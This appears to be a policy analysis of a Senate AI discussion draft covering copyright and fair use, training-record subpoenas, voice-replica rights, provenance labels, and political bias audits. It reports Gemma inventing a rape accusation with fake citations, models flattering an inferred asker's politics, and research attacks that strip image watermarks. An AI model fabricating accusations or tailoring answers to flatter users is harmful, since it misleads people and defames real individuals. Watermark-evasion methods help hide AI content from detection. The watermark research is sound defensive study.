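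The word "processing" may add little to the rule, although it sounds like the broadest term in it. Fair use is a defense to infringement, and analyzing a work does not infringe unless it involves copying or another act that the law reserves to the owner. Removing the defense would not change that. In practice, a computer almost always has to copy a file to process it.

Title XV uses the draft's general definition of AI, which covers software that makes predictions or recommendations even if it generates no text or images. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that it was fair use for a plagiarism-detection service to store students' essays and compare new ones with them. If the service used those essays to train AI that detects copying, the draft would take away its fair use defense.

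The new subsection has no exception for universities or noncommercial research, although its heading mentions "commercial use". A linguist training a small model on 500 recent novels to study dialogue would need permission for each one. The heading also mentions inference, which means running a finished model, but the rule covers only training and development. If a student pasted a news article into a chatbot to get a summary, a court would still apply the four fair use factors to the student's copy.

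Title XV could also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has said that fair use helps keep copyright compatible with the First Amendment, and has suggested that courts should look harder at laws that alter copyright's "traditional contours." Developers could argue that abolishing fair use for an entire technology alters those contours. Copyright owners could reply that developers remain free to express any idea and only have to pay for the works they copy.

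### Distilled models and AI-generated works

Section 1501 presumes that a distilled model, meaning one trained on the output of another model, incorporates copyrighted material. To overcome the presumption, the developer must prove either that it used only authorized material or that the distilled model neither contains nor can reproduce protected expression from the other model's training data. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

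Suppose a startup trains a customer service model on answers it bought from a large AI company. The startup would have to show that its model cannot reproduce text from that company's training data, which the startup cannot inspect. It could not request a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, because only copyright owners and their representatives could do so.

The rule on outputs needs the most revision. AI would infringe copyright by generating anything that "reproduces or derives from copyrighted works", and the drafters left out the word "unauthorized" here. Read literally, the rule would treat a record company's AI remix of its own song as infringement. "Derives from" is also much broader than "derivative work", the legal term for translations, sequels, film versions and other adaptations, because everything a language model writes derives in some sense from its training data. The rule also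 does not specify who is liable when a user writes the prompt, one company runs the chatbot and another built the model.

Section 1502 is more carefully drafted, using the established term "derivative works" and covering only those that AI produces without the copyright owner's authorization. These works would be infringing, and nobody could claim copyright in them. Courts can already find that an unauthorized sequel infringes, so the section would matter most where someone now has a fair use defense. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. A comedian who generated a similar parody with AI would probably lose that defense, even though it would still be available for a parody written without AI.

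The section also states that it does not permit anyone to register a work that incorporates infringing AI material. The Copyright Office might therefore refuse to register a whole film because of one scene. A refusal would harm the film's owner, since the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement.

### Models trained before the change

Title XV does not address past training, whereas Title XII, on digital replicas, creates liability only for conduct after enactment. Courts would probably presume that Title XV, like the repeal of Section 230, does not apply to earlier conduct.

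Copyright owners would have one argument for applying section 1501 to earlier events. Its heading calls it a "clarification", and courts sometimes apply a clarifying law retroactively on the theory that it only explains what the law already meant. The argument is weak because Alsup and Chhabria had both ruled for developers on training, and a law that reverses their rulings is hard to describe as a clarification.

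Even if the old law still covered older models, a developer that reused its dataset to train a new model would make new copies. Developers replace their models often, so protection for past training would soon lose much of its value. The output rule could also apply to anything an older model generated after the start date.

### How a copyright owner could demand training records

Blackburn and Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wrote the TRAIN Act for owners who suspect that a developer used their work but cannot prove it. Copyright law already has a similar procedure, which lets owners ask a court clerk to make an online service identify a user accused of piracy. The new one would work as follows:

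1. The owner, or a representative, must believe in good faith that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of the owner's works. The belief must be sincere, but the owner need not supply evidence for it.
2. The owner files a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, together with a sworn declaration. The declaration must state this belief and promise to use the records only to protect the owner's rights.
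3. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena promptly. No judge reviews the request, and the owner does not need to have filed a lawsuit.
4. The owner delivers the subpoena. The developer must then promptly hand over copies of the owner's works that it used, or records that identify them "with certainty".
5. If the developer refuses, a court can enforce the subpoena like any other. In a later lawsuit, the court would presume that the developer copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

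*Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the sworn declaration and the limit to the requester's own works as safeguards for developers. A court could also punish requests made in bad faith. These limits would stop a rival from demanding a developer's full list of training data, but a law firm could still send subpoenas for thousands of clients, since each client would need only a sincere suspicion.

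The presumption in step 5 covers copying, which is only part of an infringement case. Today, a developer could admit copying a novel and still win on fair use. If Title XV also became law, copying for training without permission would normally be enough for the copyright owner to win.

The TRAIN Act does not require developers to keep records of their training data, so a developer that had deleted its dataset could say it had nothing to hand over. A court would have to decide whether that counted as refusal. The act also forbids copyright owners to disclose the records to "any other person" without authorization. Read literally, this ban might require an author to get the developer's consent before showing the records to her own lawyer. An exception for lawyers and courts would fix this.

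Title XIV also has a rule for works that carry machine-readable data about their origin. Anyone who knowingly trained AI on such a work for a commercial purpose would need the owner's express consent and would have to meet the owner's terms, including any payment. The owner could sue for compensation without having registered the work.

### A novelist with three books in a dataset

Suppose a novelist registered the copyright in each of her three novels on publication. Her publisher holds the rights and pays her royalties, so she is a "beneficial owner" who could both sue and request a subpoena. An AI company downloads pirated copies of two of the novels, buys and scans the third, and trains a chatbot on all three.

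| Issue | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the company used | She may have to sue first and then ask for the records | She can obtain a subpoena without suing |
| The two pirated novels | Strong claim over the downloads; courts disagree about the training | The company has no fair use defense for training |
| The novel the company bought and scanned | Fair use under Alsup's ruling; perhaps not under Chhabria's, if she proves market harm | The company has no fair use defense for training |
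| A user asks for a sequel with her detective, and the chatbot writes it | Probably infringes, but who is liable is unsettled | Infringes, but who is liable is still unsettled |
| The chatbot writes a new mystery in her general style | Does not infringe | She could argue that it "derives from" her novels |

The draft would not change the amount of damages. For works registered in time, courts can award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The novelist could therefore win between $2,250 and $450,000 for all three novels. Under current law, if the court followed Alsup, she could collect only for the two pirated ones.

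An author who had not registered her books in time would have to prove her actual losses, which might be no more than the price of a license. Bloggers and amateur photographers rarely register anything, so Title XV would help them much less than it would help established authors and publishers.

### The case for requiring permission

The Authors Guild welcomed the draft and urged Congress to advance it, saying it would provide "clarity and legal certainty", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The Guild has also lobbied congressional offices for the rule on fair use, which it calls "a foundational principle" that it has long championed.

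In comments to the White House science office, the Authors Guild (2025) argued that unlicensed training takes away writers' right to decide who uses their work, and that the resulting models can compete with them. It wants developers to negotiate licenses voluntarily and opposes compulsory licenses, under which the law would let developers use works at a set price. The Guild also noted that median author incomes fell 42% between 2009 and 2018, and that full-time authors earned a median of just over $20,000 from writing in 2022. Most of that decline came before modern chatbots, so it isn't evidence that AI lowered incomes, but at these incomes many writers probably could not absorb further losses.

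Other creative industries support the draft. The music publishers' association wants Congress to reject "fake fair use arguments" so that a licensing market can develop. The Recording Industry Association of America claims that courts have "made clear" that training requires a license. That overstates the rulings, since both judges who had decided the issue for language models by then had ruled for the developer.

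The argument that AI training harms the market for copyrighted works is strong for chatbots that write novels or songs, but much weaker for a plagiarism detector or a linguist's small model, which would not compete with the works they were trained on. A rule limited to commercial generative models would protect writers from most of the competition they fear, and courts would still judge other uses under the four fair use factors.

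### Cost, licensing and China

President Trump argued in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to negotiate thousands of contracts and that China was not paying for each work (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The White House has since said that courts should settle the copyright question (Complete Music Update, 2026).

The difficulty of licensing depends on the material. Publishers can license many books at once. In 2024, HarperCollins offered an AI company three-year licenses for some of its titles at $5,000 each, split equally with the authors. At that price, the 500,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.5 billion to license. The largest developers could afford that, but a university or a new company could not.

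Licensing text from the open web is much harder. A discussion with 400 anonymous contributors may have 400 copyright owners, most of whom nobody could find. A developer would have to leave the discussion out of its training data or risk a lawsuit. If the forum's terms let it license what users post, the developer could pay the forum, but the contributors might get nothing.

Damages also worry the industry. The Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, asked Trump to have the government oppose "heavily compounded" damages and large class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). For 500,000 registered books, statutory damages can range from $375 million to $75 billion. Even a small case can ruin a company. Ross shut down in 2021, five years before it lost its appeal, and blamed the cost of the litigation,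 according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

The argument about China has some force because US copyright law generally does not cover copying done abroad. A Chinese developer could train its model in China without permission from American authors and then offer it in the United States. The output rule might apply to what the model wrote for American users, but collecting damages from the developer could be difficult. American companies could also move their training to Japan or Singapore, whose laws allow much of this copying.

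Still, the argument does not show that American developers need every work for free. It supports phasing in the rule, or applying it to models sold in the United States wherever they were trained, but Title XV does neither. Congress could also copy the European Union, which lets commercial developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. Developers would then not have to search for millions of unknown owners, but writers would have to object before a developer copied their books.

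## Voice and likeness rights and the labeling of AI content

Copyright protects songs and recordings but not voices, so a developer could license every recording it trained on and still build software that imitates the singers. Title XII, the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), would give people a federal right to control realistic digital imitations of themselves. Title XIV, the COPIED Act, would help audiences find out where a song, photograph or video came from. The two titles work separately, and labeling an imitation as AI-generated would not be a defense under Title XII.

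### A right for everyone, living or dead

The right would belong to every individual, famous or not. It would cover a digital replica only if the imitation is new, computer-generated, highly realistic and easy to identify as a particular person. A cartoon of a singer or a human impressionist wouldn't count. An edited recording of a real performance would count only if the edit materially changes its fundamental character, such as by making a speaker appear to confess to a crime. Removing background noise from a speech wouldn't meet that test.

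People could license the right during their lifetime but could not sell it outright. A license would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and could last no more than 10 years. A license for someone under 18 could last no more than five years, would need court approval, and would end on the person's 18th birthday. Union contracts that address digital replicas could set different terms.

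When a license expires, the licensee can keep using existing replicas on the same terms. An actor who licensed her voice for one video game could therefore stop the studio from cloning it for a sequel, but not from selling the first game.

When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for 10 years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they have publicly used the voice or likeness in the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office.

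The draft also covers people who died before enactment, but it does not explain how these periods would work for them. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his first 10 years ended in 1987, before anyone could have filed for renewal. The U.S. Senate's separate *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as a committee rewrote it in June, would let the heirs of people who died at least 10 years before enactment register during a 90-day window. It would also count the continued sale of old recordings as public use, so Presley's heirs could probably keep the right until 2047.

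### Who would pay, and how much

Title XII would make people liable for making a replica available to the public if they know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that the right holder did not authorize it. Making a replica in private would not violate the title.

A toolmaker is liable if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that its product mainly exists to imitate specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed as a way to make such imitations. The maker of a general voice generator would not be liable even if some customers misused it, but a company would be if it advertised its app as an unauthorized clone of a named singer.

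Platforms have more protection. Senator Blackburn's office says they are liable if they know a replica is unauthorized, but the text requires a formal notice or a court order, or proof that the platform willfully avoided receiving one. If a moderator recognized a fake before any notice arrived, the platform would not yet be liable. Section 230 would not shield platforms even before its repeal, because the draft classifies Title XII as an intellectual property law.

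The injured person could recover either the actual loss plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or the fixed amount below, whichever is larger.

| Defendant | For each work containing the replica | For each illegal tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 | $25,000 |
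| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations that involved malice, fraud or knowledge that the conduct was illegal. A winning plaintiff would also recover attorney fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

### How removal would work

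A platform that hosts users' uploads can avoid liability by following a procedure similar to the one for pirated music and films:

1. The right holder or a representative sends a signed notice to the platform's registered agent. It must identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
2. The platform removes the material as soon as is technically and practically feasible.
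3. The platform also removes matching copies that users upload later. It finds them with a digital fingerprint, a code that software computes from the file.
4. The platform takes reasonable steps to tell both the right holder and the uploader about the removal.

Step 3 does not cover copies that were already on the site, so a singer might have to send a separate notice for each one. The platform also chooses its own fingerprinting method. The simplest method produces a completely different code if someone trims one second from a song, so it would catch only exact copies.

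### A song in a cloned voice

In 2023, an anonymous producer released a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies, uses the song as an example of what the NO FAKES Act could make illegal.

A fan might write an original song, clone a living singer's voice with general-purpose software and post the result on a video site as an "AI version". Under Title XII, he would owe the singer at least $5,000 if he knew he lacked permission, even though he copied none of her songs. If he made a $40,000 profit from advertising, she could claim that instead. If she had an exclusive recording contract, her record company could sue him too.

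The software company would owe nothing, and neither would the site if it promptly removed the song after receiving a notice. If the fan had posted anonymously, the singer could use a procedure like the TRAIN Act's to obtain a subpoena ordering the site to identify the fan.

### A satirical video of a senator

Title XII has exceptions for several uses that the right would otherwise restrict:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant.
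- Documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody.
- Fleeting or negligible uses.
- Advertisements for any of these, if the replica is relevant to the work.

None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The exception for biographical works also does not cover some uses of a cloned singing voice in a film soundtrack.

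If a comedian posted an AI video of a senator selling his vote at a drive-through window, the satire exception should protect the comedian. But a court would have to decide whether the video was "consistent with the public interest" in "bona fide" satire, and the draft defines neither phrase. A realistic clip of the senator announcing that the polls had closed early would be much harder to defend, even if the account that posted it had a humorous name.

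The comedian may lose her audience long before a court considers the exception for satire. The senator can truthfully complain that the video is an unauthorized digital replica. The draft penalizes people who send notices without checking in good faith whether the material is a digital replica, but it does not explicitly require them to consider whether it is satire. A court might infer such a duty, as a federal appeals court did for copyright in 2015 when it held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a removal notice.

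If the site kept the video up and a court later rejected the satire defense, the site would owe at least $25,000. Under the draft, a platform would owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. That limit would not help a platform that recognized the replica but reasonably believed the video was satire. The Senate committee's version has the same gap, which Congress could close by extending the protection to reasonable mistakes about the exceptions.

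The draft gives the comedian no simple way to appeal. If she sued the senator within 14 days of learning about the removal, the site could restore the video without risking damages, but it would not have to. The Senate bill would improve her position by requiring the senator to state a good-faith belief that no exception applied and letting the comedian send a counter-notice. The site could then restore the video after 14 days unless the senator sued. But a notary would have to witness the comedian's signature, and the senator would receive her address, so many anonymous satirists would probably give up.

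### How labels and watermarks work

Title XIV covers two ways of marking digital content. One is content provenance information, a machine-readable record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Several large technology companies use a system called Content Credentials, in which software attaches to the file a cryptographically signed record of the tool used and the edits made. Another program can then check whether anyone has altered the file or the record. A screenshot of an image does not carry the original's record.

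Watermarking hides a signal in the content itself. An image generator might adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector recognizes. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot. Neither method shows that an image is truthful, since a camera can attach a valid record to a photograph of a staged scene.

### What Title XIV would require

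The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a partnership with industry to help develop voluntary standards for provenance records, watermarks and the detection of AI content. NIST would also research how well these technologies resist tampering and run prize competitions with other agencies. The draft sets no deadline for the standards. NIST's only deadline is to carry out a public education campaign within one year.

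Two years after enactment, companies that sell tools for creating content would have to let users attach provenance information. If a user did so, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make the information hard to remove. The requirement would cover both AI tools and ordinary software whose main purpose is creating or substantially modifying text, images, audio or video, so it would probably apply to a word processor. Senator Blackburn's office describes it more narrowly, as a rule for AI tools that generate "creative or journalistic content".

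Users would choose whether to label their content, which greatly limits what Title XIV could do about deception. A comedian might label her video, but a scammer who cloned a grandson's voice to ask for bail money would not. Title XIV would be more useful to people who want to prove that their work is genuine. A news agency, for example, could attach a record to each of its photographs for readers to check.

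Provenance information is useful only if it survives publication, so Title XIV would ban large platforms from removing it or separating it from the content. The ban would cover platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users for three of the previous 12 months. A platform could break the ban just by using compression software that discards the information. Everyone else would break the law only if they knowingly removed or altered the information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice.

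Platforms may remove the information for security research but not to protect privacy. If a protester asked a social network to delete her name from a photograph's record, the network could violate the ban by doing so. An exception for requests from people identified in the record would fix this.

The FTC and state officials could enforce Title XIV, and owners of labeled content could sue for compensation and legal costs. Unlike Title XII, Title XIV sets no fixed damages, so a photographer whose credit was removed would have to prove her losses. The rule requiring consent to train AI on labeled works also covers using her photograph commercially to generate AI images.

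### How well the markings survive

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this. One video is a small test, but the result is discouraging. Platforms could fix this failure, and Title XIV would partly address it. Its ban on removing the credentials would keep them available, but the ban would not require platforms to display a warning.

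Watermarks survive many ordinary edits but not determined attacks. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues tested a method that adds random noise to an image and then reconstructs it with generative AI. In results first published in 2023, the method removed 93% to 99% of one particularly resilient watermark, while the simpler attacks used for comparison removed no more than 3%. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner developed an attack that needs no access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. In their 2025 paper, detectors recognized no more than 43% of the images after the attack, even with the most resistant watermark.

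Audio watermarks have similar problems, which matters for singers whose voices are cloned. Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking methods in 2025 against many kinds of distortion, and none withstood them all.

Developers may have improved their watermarks since these experiments, but a scammer can also use software that never adds one. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a recording is real, though an intact one can identify AI content from people who did not try to hide it. The research supports giving NIST money and time to improve the technology, but it does not yet justify relying on labels to protect voters or fraud victims.

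### Creators' support and the free speech objection

Title XII has unusually broad support for a bill that would place duties on technology companies. S&P Global (2026) reported that the coalition behind the Senate bill includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. One likely reason is that the bill protects general-purpose tools and gives platforms a clear way to avoid liability. Blackburn argues in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness".

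The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that critics warn of a "heckler's veto", in which people get speech removed just by complaining about it. NetChoice's Amy Bos said the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to take down lawful material.

Supporters can point to the satire exception and the penalty of at least $25,000 for each false notice. The penalty would deter people who invent claims, but not a politician who sincerely believes a joke about him is illegal. The objection is strong against the removal procedure in Blackburn's draft and somewhat weaker against the Senate bill, which added the counter-notice. It is much weaker against the right itself, since few people would defend an advertisement that uses a cloned celebrity to sell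 a product she has never heard of.

Courts would probably see a similar difference. In 1977, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. In 1988, the Court ruled that it did protect a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. More recently, the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued over a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge blocked most of the law. That law let many people other than the candidate sue. Title XII would let fewer people sue, but a judge could still object if it led platforms to remove parodies before anyone had ruled on them.

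### Where the two source bills stand

The NO FAKES Act began as a discussion draft in 2023. Its sponsors introduced versions in 2024 and 2025, and the current one on May 20, 2026, two months after Blackburn released her larger draft. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* suggested that the bill's revisions and new supporters might give it its best chance so far. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, although Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies. The White House had included the bill in its June offer on state AI laws, Stan reported.

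On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected, questioning whether the bill might apply to satire or the kind of AI videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that it targets scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn. The bill could still get an ordinary vote, but that would take more of the Senate's limited time.

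The COPIED Act has attracted less attention. Senators Maria Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced it in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025, when it went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. It had not become law when Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act. According to Raw Story, Cruz called his own law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted.

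## Political bias audits and federal purchasing rules

Title VIII would require yearly audits of "high-risk" AI systems for political bias, including systems that only private companies use. Title XVI would bar federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Title VIII is harder to defend constitutionally, because the government has more freedom to choose its own software than to judge the opinions in software that others use.

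### A yearly audit with no pass mark

Section 801 of the discussion draft would require each provider of a high-risk system to arrange an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor would look for "viewpoint discrimination" and for discrimination based on political affiliation. The provider would have to give the auditor access to its systems and records and report the results to the FTC within 180 days of the audit's end, but no one would have to publish the report.

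Discrimination based on affiliation is fairly easy to recognize, as when a lender's software scores registered Republicans lower than Democrats with the same finances. In First Amendment law, "viewpoint discrimination" means that the government restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses, but the draft does not define the term for software. It could cover a chatbot that refuses to help conservative users, writes better arguments for one side, or just agrees with one party more often.

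Auditors would have to reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting phrase that means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules, but Title VIII does not specify a test, a sample size, how much bias counts as a failure or what qualifications an auditor needs, and it does not direct the FTC to set them. A provider could therefore choose the auditor with the most lenient method.

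The title also doesn't prohibit the bias that auditors find. According to the March summary from Senator Blackburn's office, the audits would "prevent" discrimination, but the bill's text only requires them to "detect" it. A company that reported severe bias and changed nothing would still comply with the title. If the company had advertised its system as neutral, the FTC might pursue it under existing law.

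In December, Senator Blackburn's office described broader audits that would cover "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". Those characteristics normally include race and sex, which state rules on algorithmic discrimination also cover. The March text keeps only political affiliation, although the title's heading is still "Bias Mitigation and Equity". The summary emphasizes conservatives, but the text would equally protect people with other political affiliations, including socialists.

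Companies and federal agencies above the FTC's size thresholds would also have to give "all personnel" yearly ethics training on high-risk AI, using a curriculum the FTC would write. A large airline that uses AI to plan its maintenance would apparently have to train its baggage handlers. Limiting the training to people who build, buy or use such systems would avoid most of the waste.

### A hiring tool, a police tool and a chatbot

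A system is high-risk if, "due to its deployment context", it poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. The draft mentions education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and lets the FTC decide which systems are high-risk. The same model could therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another.

| System | Would Title VIII cover it? | What an auditor could test |
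|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Almost certainly | Whether a résumé scores lower if it mentions the College Republicans instead of the College Democrats |
| Police software that scans social media for threats | Almost certainly | Whether it flags equally violent posts from the left and the right equally often |
| Police software that matches faces | Probably | Very little; errors related to race or sex are outside the audit |
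| A general chatbot for use at home | Unclear | Whether it treats matching requests from both sides alike |
| The same chatbot, sold to schools as a tutor | Probably | The same, plus how it grades essays with opposing opinions |

The hiring tool is the easiest to audit. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the political club listed and compare the scores. A difference would be useful to know about even though federal law, unlike some state laws, doesn't generally stop private employers from considering an applicant's politics.

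General chatbots are the hardest case. The FTC could argue that a chatbot that answers questions about voting puts people's rights at risk. But if answering questions were enough, the limit to certain deployment contexts would exclude almost nothing, and a company could challenge the FTC's decision in court.

The draft also never defines "provider", so it is unclear who would have to pay for an audit. If a retailer ranks applicants with a software company's tool that runs on a third company's language model, any of the three might meet the definition. Title VII's separate definitions of "developer" and "deployer" would have been an obvious starting point for one.

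### What Gemma invented about Blackburn

Blackburn's most detailed evidence of bias concerns Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download and adapt. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, she criticized Google over Gemma's false claims about Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing the company for defamation. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a second case. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma had fabricated an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign, with links to nonexistent news articles. Neither the accusation nor the trooper existed, and the campaign took place in 1998.

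Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its platform for developers, as Engadget reported in *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. Google's Karan Bhatia then told Blackburn that such errors are common to language models and affect people "across the political spectrum", according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). He said she could see this by putting a nonpartisan name into the question, and that Google had not designed Gemma to be a factual assistant.

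Blackburn was not satisfied, and her office published a second letter in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). The letter pointed out that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Blackburn concluded that Google knew how to prevent the harm and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards.

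That is a good argument that Google was careless, but it does not show political bias. To test for bias, someone could ask Gemma the same question about all 100 senators, dozens of times each, and compare how often it invents crimes by members of each party. In her October letter, Blackburn alleges a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" but includes no such comparison.

Title VIII might not have helped Blackburn. The FTC might not have considered Gemma high-risk, because it is a general model, and an audit for discrimination could miss a model that defames members of both parties equally. Title VII suits her complaint better because it counts damage to reputation as a harm.

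### Studies of political slant

Stronger evidence comes from asking many models the same questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers with those of 60,000 Americans in a 2022 election survey. On a left-right scale built from 46 questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and the Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI were the most conservative on average. The scale is rough, explaining only 32% of the variation in people's answers.

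Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge what 24 language models wrote on 30 political topics, collecting 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Raters found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that raters saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

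The agreement between the parties makes this study hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But an accurate answer can still seem slanted, and many people would rate an accurate answer about who won the 2020 election that way. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

A third approach looks for double standards. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired topics such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. Another AI model scored whether the tone and framing matched across each pair and, separately, whether the answers gave real help. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to make a "blanket attack" on Islam.

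Phan and colleagues tested seven leading models, which scored between 25% and 47% for matching tone and between 64% and 88% for helpfulness. The scores measure unequal treatment but not which side benefits. Grok 4.3 had the lowest tone score, even though earlier Grok models were the most conservative in the comparison with voters. The researchers also retrained a small model to treat both sides alike, which raised its tone score from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of bias without making a model refuse political questions.

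Developers' own tests have produced more flattering results. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics and said its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any political bias, but most of those replies have nothing to do with politics. A month later, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of opposing requests. It rated two of its Claude models even-handed in 94% and 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Both companies mainly used their own models as graders, but Anthropic ranked two competitors above itself and released its questions so that others could repeat the test.

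### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

The results depend heavily on the method. GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's test, while its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 38% for tone on Phan's. The tests measure different things, and both seem acceptable under Title VIII. If the FTC informally treated 80% as a pass, a company's choice of auditor could decide whether it passed.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to standard political questionnaires. On 500 survey questions that divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Identifying the asker as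 a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%. This change was smaller, partly because the models had less room to move left.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe this person, they usually guessed a researcher or pollster. An audit that uses plain questionnaires may therefore partly measure how a model flatters academics. Törnberg and Schimmel do not dismiss the lean, since it appeared in all six models on three questionnaires. They recommend testing each model with a realistic range of users.

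Their experiment raises a question that Title VIII leaves open. If a chatbot gives conservative answers to conservatives and liberal answers to liberals, an auditor could call that either equal service or discrimination based on each user's politics.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds a left-libertarian tendency among larger models but warns against concluding that every model has a stable ideology. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral and proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality in individual answers, whole systems or the wider market.

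On open questions about policy, no test seems able to identify the correct political center. An answer on abortion that sounds moderate in Massachusetts may sound radical in Tennessee. Auditors can still check whether a résumé's score changes when the political club listed on it changes, or whether a chatbot writes a fundraising letter for one party and refuses to write one for the other. An audit law would be much more workable if it named comparisons like these.

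### What federal agencies could buy

Title XVI would turn an existing order into a statute. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
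- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order's examples of the problem include a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Section 1601 divides the two principles into seven requirements and again gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its only example of a dogma.

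The draft rewords the order's last requirement badly. The order allows partisan judgments that a user prompts, such as the best conservative case against a tax when a congressional liaison asks for it. The draft instead forbids built-in judgments "with respect to an output that is not prompted". Nearly everything a language model writes responds to a prompt, so this requirement, read literally, would forbid almost nothing. The other requirements would still apply, and restoring the order's wording would easily fix this one.

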